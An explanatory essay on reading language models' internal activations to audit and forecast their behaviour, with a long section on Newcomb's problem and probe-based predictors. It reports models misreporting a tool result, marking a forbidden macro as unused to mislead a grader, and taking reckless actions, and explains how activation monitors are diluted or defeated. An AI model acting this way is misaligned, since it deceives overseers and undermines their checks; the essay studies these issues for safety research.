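Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data.

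This is the closest the audit came to a forecast. The descriptions pointed to the model's behaviour before it appeared in the transcript, but the researchers produced them afterwards, for transcripts they had picked because the model switched languages. We don't know how often the descriptions mention a foreign language when the model goes on to answer in English, so we can't work out a false-alarm rate. The researchers did make a successful prediction, but it was about the training data, not what the model would do next.

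In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model misreported the result, so an overseer watching for deception would have had no earlier warning. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

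The researchers checked this account with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to a given output. The graphs also showed the model relying more on its earlier answer than on the tool's. The researchers call such checks independent because they use different methods, but Anthropic's own staff carried them out.

In one case from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a script despite instructions not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Anyone who read the script could have found the violation, but the model never wrote down the reasoning about a grader.

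In a smaller experiment, descriptions revealed information that influenced a model's choice, but not the choice itself. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The descriptions mentioned the reward and showed both odd and even answers under consideration, but didn't indicate which kind the model would give. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The model gave odd numbers more often, so the reward information did influence its choice. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

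The researchers found a clearer forecast in poetry. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote the second. The description at the line break, before the model had written anything, mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end its line. When the researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description and steered the model with the difference, the rhyme changed about half the time. But the first line is about a carrot, so a person might guess the rhyme too, and the researchers don't claim an advantage over text here. They also ran five tests of whether descriptions recover known information, and note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of them.

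### Signs that a model suspects a test

The auditors also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it, a task on which many laboratory probes had done poorly. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the verbalizer describe each one, and flagged the response if a grading model found suspicion of a test in any description.

This measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its writing. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried this.

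The percentages mean little on their own. With 50 descriptions per response, a grader that wrongly flags one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of responses ($1-0.999^{50}$). The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states in its response. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the descriptions revealed them, because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant passage. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside it showed no suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one evaluation or condition with another. Such comparisons could still help an overseer decide how far to trust a model's good behaviour in a test, but they don't predict what the model will do outside tests.

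### A benchmark for automated auditors

The researchers tested whether the descriptions help an investigation by giving an auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model with a planted secret. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues had trained this model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The agent succeeded if it established that Haiku had learned that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models.

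Agents with the autoencoder could succeed without seeing any of the training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, didn't reliably help. When agents could search all the training data, the autoencoder's descriptions raised their success rate further. But when they could search only the early training data, which contained the fictitious study, they did well by searching alone, and the descriptions added nothing.

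The grading rules may have favoured the new method a little. The researchers added a clause to an earlier rubric to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the rubric undervalued. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights contained the fictitious study. The researchers see this as a way of drawing out information stored in the model, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a mention of the study came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights.

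Agents with the descriptions were better at connecting Haiku's odd habits to their causes, but they did not find significantly more habits. Knowing the cause could help an auditor predict behaviour. For example, an auditor who had the list of 52 biases could predict that Haiku would also act on the five it had never practised. The benchmark's main score did not depend on such predictions.

### False details and high costs

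The descriptions often contain false statements, called confabulations, about the text in front of the model. Further training didn't make them rarer. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

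All these checks concern claims about the text, because anyone can compare those claims with the text itself. A claim such as "the model plans to mislead the grader" can't be checked this way. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it may infer a motive that the activation doesn't contain, which a linear probe is too simple to do.

The method also takes too much computation for live monitoring. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens of output, and the researchers consider it impractical to do this for longer transcripts. An auditor therefore has to choose a few passages, usually ones where something has already gone wrong.

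*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to find unspoken reasoning, by identifying the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. For forecasting, this method has the same problem that Han and colleagues found in probes, because a model may be ready to mention an option it is about to reject.

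### Internal readings in system cards

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a document about the model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), cites the model's behaviour as evidence that it is aligned. Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit that runs it through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to the audit.

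METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). It had ten business days of access for capability tests and studied how much the model might speed up AI research. The evaluation wasn't an outside check on the model's intentions, and METR states that its summary doesn't try to assess the model's alignment.

Anthropic has used internal readings more directly with other models. The system card for Opus 4.6 lists sections on inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and on "white-box model diffing". *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and checked them for internal features associated with deception, reward hacking, evaluation awareness and distress. Such a system can find cases that a reader would miss, but it works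 on transcripts that already exist.

The assessment of Claude Mythos 5, which *claude fable 5* reproduces online, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware the actions were transgressive "while it engages in them". Someone monitoring such readings could perhaps stop an action before it is complete. But a model's awareness that an action is wrong doesn't necessarily predict whether it will take that action. Chen and colleagues, for example, found that models preferred tool calls they had correctly judged forbidden. To use the readings as a forecast, Anthropic would need to know how often they also appear when the model considers such an action and decides against it.

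Anthropic raised its overall rating of alignment risk after incidents in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, referred to an earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, rated the risk as low "rather than very low". Anthropic explained that recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The change in rating doesn't show whether any reading of the models' internals gave a warning beforehand.

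The rating remained low for the newer Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi tentatively agrees with the rating but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". If that is fair, even a worrying measurement of the model's internals has no fixed effect on the rating.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google has put activation probes into public versions of Gemini to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read the model's activations as it processes a user's prompt, but they are trained to detect whether the request is harmful, not to predict whether Gemini will help or refuse.

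Probes that worked on short prompts failed on very long ones. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then hid attack requests among whole code repositories, in prompts often close to a million tokens long. The table gives error rates for four of the research probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the text directly.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
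|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Most of this follows from how the monitor combines token scores. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 5, each ordinary token scores −1, and the alarm goes off above 0. The attack averages 5 by itself, but with 900,000 tokens of ordinary code around it, the average falls to −0.999 and the alarm doesn't go off. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but then any single token can cause a false alarm. If an ordinary token crosses the threshold once in a million times, independently of the others, a 100-token prompt causes a false alarm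 about 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time.

The probe the researchers selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Ordinary code elsewhere can't dilute a harmful window's score, and a single odd token is less likely to trigger a false alarm. Training a weighted-average probe on long prompts also solved the problem, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but it took 22 times as much compute.

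Conversations that start innocently and turn malicious over several turns remained hard to detect. The selected probe missed 26% of these attacks and Flash missed 14%, but the probe wrongly flagged only 7% of legitimate questions about security, such as how a famous breach happened, while Flash flagged 14%. Sending only the probe's uncertain cases to Flash, much as McKenzie and colleagues did with other models, worked better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that people who set out to defeat activation monitors can make them fail.

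### How many alarms are real

Even a monitor with low error rates may produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases that are harmful, $r$ the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of harmless cases that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful cases, flags 1% of harmless ones, and one case in 10,000 is harmful. In a million cases, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless cases. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. A reviewer would go through more than 100 alarms for each real one, and might well stop reading them carefully. With the selected Gemini probe's error rates on short prompts, and the same assumed rate of harmful cases, about 1.3% of alarms would be real.

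For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless cases. To be 95% confident of that rate, by the formula given earlier, an overseer would need to set the threshold at the highest score among about 31,500 independent harmless cases. That threshold might be so high that the monitor misses most harmful cases.

Sending the alarms to a second monitor is more practical. If the second monitor confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain from the original million cases, so 46% are real. The second monitor runs on only 1% of the traffic, so it can be a large and expensive model. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is probably untrue, because a legitimate security question that triggers one may also trigger the other.

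Gao's experiments show that even the first monitor is hard to get right. None of the four met his conditions for a valid alarm, which include a threshold fixed in advance, a low false-alarm rate on new cases and enough harmful cases to test it. Adding activations sometimes improved on a monitor that used only the text. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless cases, it raised the share of upcoming refusals caught from 61% to 72%, and the share of high-stakes conversations caught from 38% to 64%. However, the text monitor for those conversations used only simple features of the wording.

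The activations did not measurably improve forecasts of whether an agent would carry out an attacker's instructions, which is the task closest to what an overseer needs. The text monitor was stronger for this task because it included forecasts by a language model with 14 billion weights. At the 10% setting, the combined monitor caught the same harmful cases as the text monitor. At the 5% setting, the text monitor caught two of the 38 harmful cases and the combined monitor caught one.

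A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a better alarm either. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to focus on low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection much worse. Gao treats both results as exploratory because he had already seen the test data.

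Monitors can also perform differently across environments, which averages don't show. The agent in the attack experiment worked in several simulated environments, including one based on the messaging service Slack. At the 5% setting, the monitors caught attacks only in Slack tasks. The text monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those in Slack. An operator who looked only at the overall figures wouldn't know that Slack users would face most of the interruptions.

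## Newcomb problems and the accuracy a predictor needs

### The threshold

Evidential and causal decision theory can recommend different choices in a Newcomb problem even when the predictor is wrong nearly half the time, whereas a monitor that is wrong a quarter of the time would overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

To see why, call the large prize $L$ and the small prize $S$. Let $r_1$ be the share of one-boxers whose choice the predictor forecasts correctly, and $r_2$ the same share for two-boxers. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines evidential decision theory as choosing the act $a$ with the highest $E(U \mid A=a)$, the average payoff among agents who in fact choose $a$. One-boxers find the large prize whenever the predictor is right about them, and two-boxers find it whenever the predictor is wrong, so

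$$E(U \mid \text{one}) = r_1 L, \qquad E(U \mid \text{two}) = (1-r_2)L + S.$$

Taking one box has the higher value when

$$r_1 + r_2 - 1 > \frac{S}{L}.$$

The left side equals $r_1-(1-r_2)$, which is how much more often one-boxers find the large prize than two-boxers do. Causal decision theory, in Sjölander's notation, compares $E(U(a))$, the average payoff if someone outside the system set every agent's act to $a$. Setting the acts this way wouldn't change what is already in the boxes. If the large prize is there for a share $f$ of agents, taking one box is worth $fL$ on average and taking both is worth $fL+S$, so taking both always has the higher average payoff.

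If the predictor is equally accurate for both groups, the condition becomes $r > \tfrac{1}{2} + S/2L$.

| Large prize as a multiple of the small one | Accuracy above which the theories disagree |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the usual version) | 50.05% |
| 100 | 50.5% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 1.001 | 99.95% |

With the usual prizes, almost any predictor that beats chance is accurate enough. By the bell-curve formula given earlier, even the word counter in *Why2Speak*, with an AUROC of 0.63, could be right about 59% of the time if it did equally well on Newcomb choices. White-box access would matter more if the prizes were closer in size. If the large prize is twice the small one, a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.83.

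The predictor in the earlier example, which examines nobody and always guesses "one box", has $r_1=1$ and $r_2=0$, so $r_1+r_2-1=0$. Because this is never more than $S/L$, the predictor creates no conflict between the theories, even if 99 choosers in 100 take one box and it is therefore right 99% of the time. If it learned to recognise one two-boxer in 20 without making any new mistakes, its overall accuracy would rise only to 99.05%, but $r_1+r_2-1$ would rise to 0.05. The theories would then disagree when the large prize is 1,000 times the small one, but not when it is ten times. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a predictor has created a Newcomb problem, so a researcher has to report $r_1$ and $r_2$ separately.

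Neal describes an exception in which the predictor makes the same guess for everyone, but the choosers don't know what it guessed. Suppose they know only that either 80% or 20% of the population takes one box, that the two are equally likely, and that the predictor has filled everyone's box if the figure is 80%. Someone who considers herself typical and takes one box should be 80% confident that one-boxers are the majority, and therefore that her box is full. Evidential decision theory tells her to take one box. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same population.

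The formula also leads to some strange recommendations when the two accuracies are far apart. Neal imagines a predictor that is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. Taking one box yields $200,000 on average and taking both yields $101,000, so evidential decision theory recommends one box, even though a one-boxer has an 80% chance of getting nothing. Neal wonders whether people who accept the theory would actually take one box in this case.

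### A predictor that could exist today

Neal argues that a moderately accurate version of Newcomb's problem is feasible with ordinary methods, though philosophers have often dismissed the problem as science fiction. He lists thirteen conditions that such a version would have to meet. The predictor must be part of the physical world and unable to see the future. It must examine the chooser, make its forecast and fill the boxes before the chooser starts to deliberate. The chooser then has ample time to deliberate, with paper and pencil. The chooser cares only about the money and plays only once.

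The hardest condition to meet is that, given the choice they make, nothing else choosers know, including about themselves, should change the probability that the forecast was right. Neal shows how this can fail with a story other philosophers published in 2019. A game show contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and that is all the predictor has asked her about. If she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. She then learns nothing new from her choice, and both theories recommend taking both boxes.

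A language model could be in the same position. If it knows that models like it nearly always take one box, and that the predictor bases its prediction on that record, it can infer that the box is full and take both. A predictor that reads the model's activations for the particular prompt is harder to anticipate, because the model would need to know what its own activations reveal.

Neal's predictor sorts people into groups by characteristics such as where they were born, whether they have studied philosophy and how large their brains are, then guesses from how each group tends to choose. In one example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor guesses each group's more common choice, it correctly predicts about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Neal wants the two accuracies to be equal, so he has the predictor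 guess "one box" for everyone in the second group and for a random 13.9% of the first. It then correctly predicts about 77% of each. The adjustment lowers $r_1+r_2-1$ from 0.63 to 0.54, so a predictor that only needs to pass the threshold would do better without it.

Neal's predictor needs to learn how each group chooses by watching people who believe the game is real, because answers to a hypothetical question may differ from real choices. It has no track record at first, so it has to invent one. The claimed accuracy may influence people's choices, and those choices determine what accuracy is possible, so the predictor has to adjust the claim until it matches the accuracy it actually achieves. Collecting the data would be much easier with a language model, which a researcher can run on thousands of versions of the problem in an afternoon, but the claimed accuracy would still have to match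 the real one.

Language models' choices can also be random, an issue Neal discusses for people who decide by chance. Suppose half the choosers take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. It is right 80% of the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. But a chooser who knows she belongs to the first group knows her box is full, whichever way her random draw comes out. Similarly, when a developer samples a model's answers at random, the draw itself carries no information about the box. The choice is evidence only about the probabilities behind the draw, and only for a model that doesn't already know them.

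### Whether to take both boxes

Neal thinks a rational person facing his realistic predictor would take both boxes. He starts from a case on which nearly everyone agrees. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smokers would then get cancer more often than non-smokers, but someone who enjoys smoking should still smoke, because giving it up wouldn't remove the lesion.

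Supporters of evidential decision theory can accept this verdict. They say that the lesion works by producing a craving, so once the smoker notices the craving, she already has evidence of the lesion, and whether she smokes adds no further evidence. Neal therefore changes the story so that everyone has the same desire to smoke and the lesion instead affects the rule people use to make decisions. The decision itself is then the first sign of the lesion. He thinks that smoking is still clearly the right choice.

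In Neal's view, Newcomb's problem with a realistic predictor has the same structure. Genes, schooling and books influence your choice, and they also influenced the choices of the people the predictor learned from. Nobody could list all these common causes, but if you knew them, you would know how likely your box was to be full, and you would take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the causes are, Neal concludes that you should take both without knowing them. He suspects that one-boxing is tempting partly because the causes are so numerous and obscure that people lose sight of how the correlation arises.

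Neal also gives a reply from Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory. Ahmed argues that your choice is evidence of what is in the box only until you learn about the causes, so deciding before and deciding after are different problems, and the right choice can differ between them. Anyone who insists that it can't is assuming that evidence matters only if it changes your beliefs about what your act will cause, which is the point in dispute. Defenders of one-boxing can also point out that with a predictor that is right 77% of the time, one-boxers leave with 770,000 dollars on average and two-boxers with 231,000. Two-boxers answer that each of them would have left with 1,000 dollars less by taking only one box.

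Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes imposing each theory on a whole population and comparing the average results. He suggests that education or policy might do this for people. AI developers can do it by training, and the result depends on whether they train the model before or after the predictor reads it. If a developer trains the model to take one box and does so before the reading, the training causes the predictor to fill the box, so causal decision theory also recommends the training. If the training comes after the reading, it loses 1,000 dollars and gains nothing. The two theories therefore disagree much less about how to build a model that will face the boxes than about what the model should choose once it faces them.

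### Near-perfect prediction

Neal thinks that a predictor that uses groups will never be right 99.99% of the time, because someone's choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. He thinks a predictor could reach this accuracy only by simulating the person's thoughts in detail, along with the room they are in. This is close to Aaronson's claim that the problem is "you-complete".

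Neal assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, and he agrees with Aaronson that a chooser who may be the simulation should take one box. By causal decision theory, taking one box loses 1,000 dollars if she is the original and gains the original a million if she is the simulation. With equal chances of being either, one box is better by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000{,}000) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000) = 499{,}500$$

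dollars on average, provided that the simulated person cares what happens to the original. Neal even works out the best strategy against a predictor that goes by the majority of three simulations. It is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which gains eight cents on average.

Neal's claim about accuracy is more plausible for people than for language models. A model that takes one box on every run can be predicted perfectly without simulating it. When a model's choice is hard to predict, its developer can run an exact copy on the same inputs, as Neal points out. He regards the standard problem as one about human beings, and he isn't sure that the right choice is the same for an AI. He also asks whether two identical runs of an AI on two computers would be two conscious beings or one.

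By this reasoning, the method of prediction could matter to a model that follows causal decision theory. If the predictor runs a full copy, the model may be that copy, so it has a reason to take one box. A linear probe that reads the model's activations once, at the end of the prompt, doesn't create a second chooser, so the model has no such reason. A developer who tells the model only how accurate the predictor is leaves out information that could change its choice.

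### Readings that come too late

Neal says the chooser must have ample time to think after the predictor fills the boxes. If the chooser thinks before that, the thinking may influence the prediction, and causal decision theory would take that influence into account. By this standard, many accurate probe readings are taken too late to create a genuine Newcomb problem.

| When the predictor reads the model | Thinking still to come | Could the reading fill the boxes? |
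|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt, from the weights alone | All of it | Yes, but the forecast can't use the prompt |
| At the end of the prompt, before long reasoning | All the written reasoning | Yes |
| Midway through the reasoning | The rest of the reasoning | Only if the rest is substantial |
| At the end of the prompt, before an immediate answer | Almost none | No |
| After the reasoning, before the answer | None | No |

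Several of the near-perfect readings described earlier are taken just before the answer, which is too late to use them for filling the boxes. A reading taken midway through the reasoning has another problem if the model knows about it, because causal decision theory would then give the model a reason to lean towards taking one box until the reading and switch to taking both afterwards.

After a reading at the end of the prompt, the model still has time to deliberate and may change its initial tendency. With the usual prizes, the forecast can still be accurate enough to favor taking one box. Suppose the probe from the earlier example reads the initial tendency correctly 95% of the time, and the model reconsiders forty times, with a 5% chance of switching each time. The forecast is then right only about 50.7% of the time, but this is above the 50.05% threshold, and evidential decision theory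 prefers one box by about 12,000 dollars. In practice, relying on such a small advantage would require a lot of data, since it would take about 25,000 trials to distinguish 50.7% from the threshold. If the large prize is only twice the small one, the same probe is accurate enough only if the final choice matches the initial tendency at least 78% of the time.

Forecasts of human choices from brain activity have similar limits. Aaronson describes a brain-scan experiment with 60% accuracy. At that accuracy, with the usual Newcomb prizes, taking one box has an expected value of 600,000 dollars and taking both has an expected value of 401,000. Nozick presumed that at 60% everyone would take both boxes. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would take one.

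But people in that experiment had no reason to prefer either button, so the result may not apply to choices that people think through. A prediction made only a few seconds ahead also leaves little time for deliberation. For the same reason, Neal rejects the philosopher Peter Slezak's proposal to use electrical signals that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between the prediction and the choice.

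The brain-scan result also needs the kind of baseline that a probe does. Aaronson's keystroke program used no scan and was right more often. The tasks were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they show that some of the accuracy of a scan-based forecast could come from habits visible in a list of past choices. Researchers can check for this more easily in a language model, by starting each run with no history.

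### What language models choose

When asked about Newcomb's problem, language models nearly always favour one box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports how nine models answered the question "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" in June 2025. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All nine chose one box, although Mistral Small at first replied that it had no preferences and chose only when pressed.

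Philosophers are much more divided. In survey figures the same article cites, 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking one box and 39% towards taking two. Among specialists in decision theory, 20% favoured one box and 73% two. The models' answers are closer to those of users of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, where 63% of respondents to a 2013 survey favoured one box and 7% two. One possible explanation given in the article is that the models learned their answer from the forum's many posts on the subject.

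In another informal test in early 2026, seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, all chose one box. The tester then asked whether they would change their answer if the large prize were only 1,001 dollars. At that size, evidential decision theory recommends one box only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. Assuming a 99% accurate predictor, Grok calculated that one box was worth about 990 dollars and two about 1,010, but it stayed with one box. Its answer evidently didn't follow from its calculation, so an overseer who used that calculation to predict its choice would have been wrong.

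Oesterheld and colleagues studied the subject more systematically in 2024 with a large set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. They found that models with better scores on decision theory and on general benchmarks were more likely to take one box. Informal tests with one or a few replies per model can't establish such a pattern or show how often a model would answer the same prompt differently.

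A predictor that always guessed "one box" would have been right about every answer to the standard problem in each of these tests, so they don't show whether anyone can predict a model's choice by examining it. The tests also record what models say they would do in a famous puzzle. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* raises the possibility that a model might fool a weak predictor by saying it will take one box, then take both. It also suggests that models acting as agents, or models that believe the stakes are real, might choose differently.

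Further training can change a model's views on decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played a game against copies of itself. In each round, a copy could cooperate, which in effect took one point from its own score and added two to the other copy's. If both cooperated, each got one point, and if both defected, they got nothing.

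The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored each response by its average result against the other 15. Training then reinforced responses that scored above the group's average. Suppose eight responses cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator faces seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages $(7-8)/15 \approx -0.07$ points. Each defector faces eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages $16/15 \approx 1.07$. Defectors score higher than cooperators in every mixed group, so training favours defection, even though a group that always cooperated would score higher than one that always defected.

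After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory the correct theory. On 130 questions from the set by Oesterheld and colleagues, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself in such a game, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

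These are stated opinions, and the experiment didn't test whether Kimi would take both boxes. The researchers also chose a simple setting in which the effect would be easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. But the result is a reason for caution when predicting a model's choices from an old record, because training that never mentions Newcomb's problem could still change how the model responds to it. An activation reading taken before such training would be out of date. An old probe applied to the new model's activations might still work, but the overseer would need new labelled choices to find out.

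### Trials with a predictor

In an experiment published in 1992, which Neal discusses, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem. They told each person that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to several dozen earlier questions about prisoner's dilemmas, games like the one that Kimi played. Supposedly, 92% of people who took one box had found the large prize, compared with 17% of those who took both. The small prize was 20 points and the large one apparently 250. On those figures, taking one box is worth 230 points on average and taking both is worth 62.5. Of the 40 participants, 65% took one box.

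The program didn't exist. When Shafir and Tversky later looked for a rule that could have predicted the choices from the earlier answers, they found one that correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, as Neal points out, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. Only 14 of those people took both boxes. The stakes were also only around a dollar, and participants spent little time deliberating. The experiment makes it plausible that a person's choices in prisoner's dilemmas help predict that person's choice in Newcomb's problem. But philosophers have often treated the two problems as analogous, so the experiment doesn't show that unrelated decisions would be as predictive.

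The video channel Computerphile has demonstrated Newcomb's problem using one language model to predict another. According to Summify's *LLMs and Newcomb's Problem*, an online summary of the video, Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice. Haiku at first resisted treating the prompt as a real decision, but after some encouragement it took one box, as Sonnet had predicted.

Correctly predicting, once, the answer that nearly every model gives is very weak evidence of skill. The encouragement Haiku received after its first response makes the result harder to interpret, because this extra input could have affected its choice. The demonstration does show that the procedure is easy to carry out and that a model may need persuading before it makes any choice.

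None of these trials used a predictor that read activations. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* mentions training a predictor on a model's weights and activations to forecast its choices, but doesn't report trying it.

### A trial that would read activations

A researcher could run the missing trial with an open-weight model and the methods that others have used to forecast tool calls. The trial would need a fair number of choices of each kind, which the famous version of the problem won't produce. The researcher could write several hundred versions in unfamiliar terms, such as one in which a supplier forecasts whether a customer will claim a discount and packs the order before the customer decides. Some versions should have prizes close in value, since the informal tests suggest that models then disagree more. Including models before and after training like Kimi's might also help.

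The model should choose by taking an action with consequences inside the task, such as a tool call that releases points or computing time, so that the trial tests its behavior and not only its opinions.

1. Give the model the full description of the problem, including the predictor's accuracy and how it works.
2. Record the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins to reason.
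3. Have a probe forecast the choice, using a layer and a threshold selected on other versions of the problem.
4. Fill the boxes according to the forecast, and store the forecast where the model can't see it.
5. Let the model reason at length, and record what it takes.

The stated accuracy has to be true, so the researcher would measure the probe's accuracy in a pilot, put that figure into the prompt, and repeat until the stated and measured figures agree. Neal acknowledges that the two figures may never agree at a value above the threshold, although he thinks they probably will. With a language model, each round would take some computing time and require no human participants, but the early rounds would still give the model a false figure.

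The probe's accuracy would need to be compared with three baselines. A constant guess would show the accuracy possible from the base rate alone. A capable language model that reads the same prompt and has seen the same labelled examples would show how well the text alone predicts the choice. Running the same model again in full, with a different random seed, would show how predictable the choice is when the predictor can reproduce the reasoning. If the second run matches the choice 90% of the time and the probe is right 60% of the time, most of the predictable part of the choice either arises during the reasoning or is present in a form the probe can't detect. If the second run also matches only 60% of the time, the choice is mostly chance.

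The trial wouldn't have to be large. Suppose the large prize is twice the small one, so $r_1+r_2-1$ has to exceed 0.5, and the probe is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. With 200 independent choices of each kind, the estimate of that quantity would be 0.60 with a margin of error of about 0.08, just small enough to show that it exceeds 0.5. With 100 of each, the margin would be 0.11, which is too large. Repeated runs of the same prompt wouldn't count as independent, so most of the choices should come from different versions of the problem.

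The researcher could then vary how long the model reasons, to measure how quickly the early reading becomes less predictive. The researcher could also tell some models that the predictor is a probe and others that it runs a full copy of the model, stating the same accuracy for each. If Neal is right about simulations, a model that reasons by causal decision theory might take both boxes against the probe but only one against the copy.

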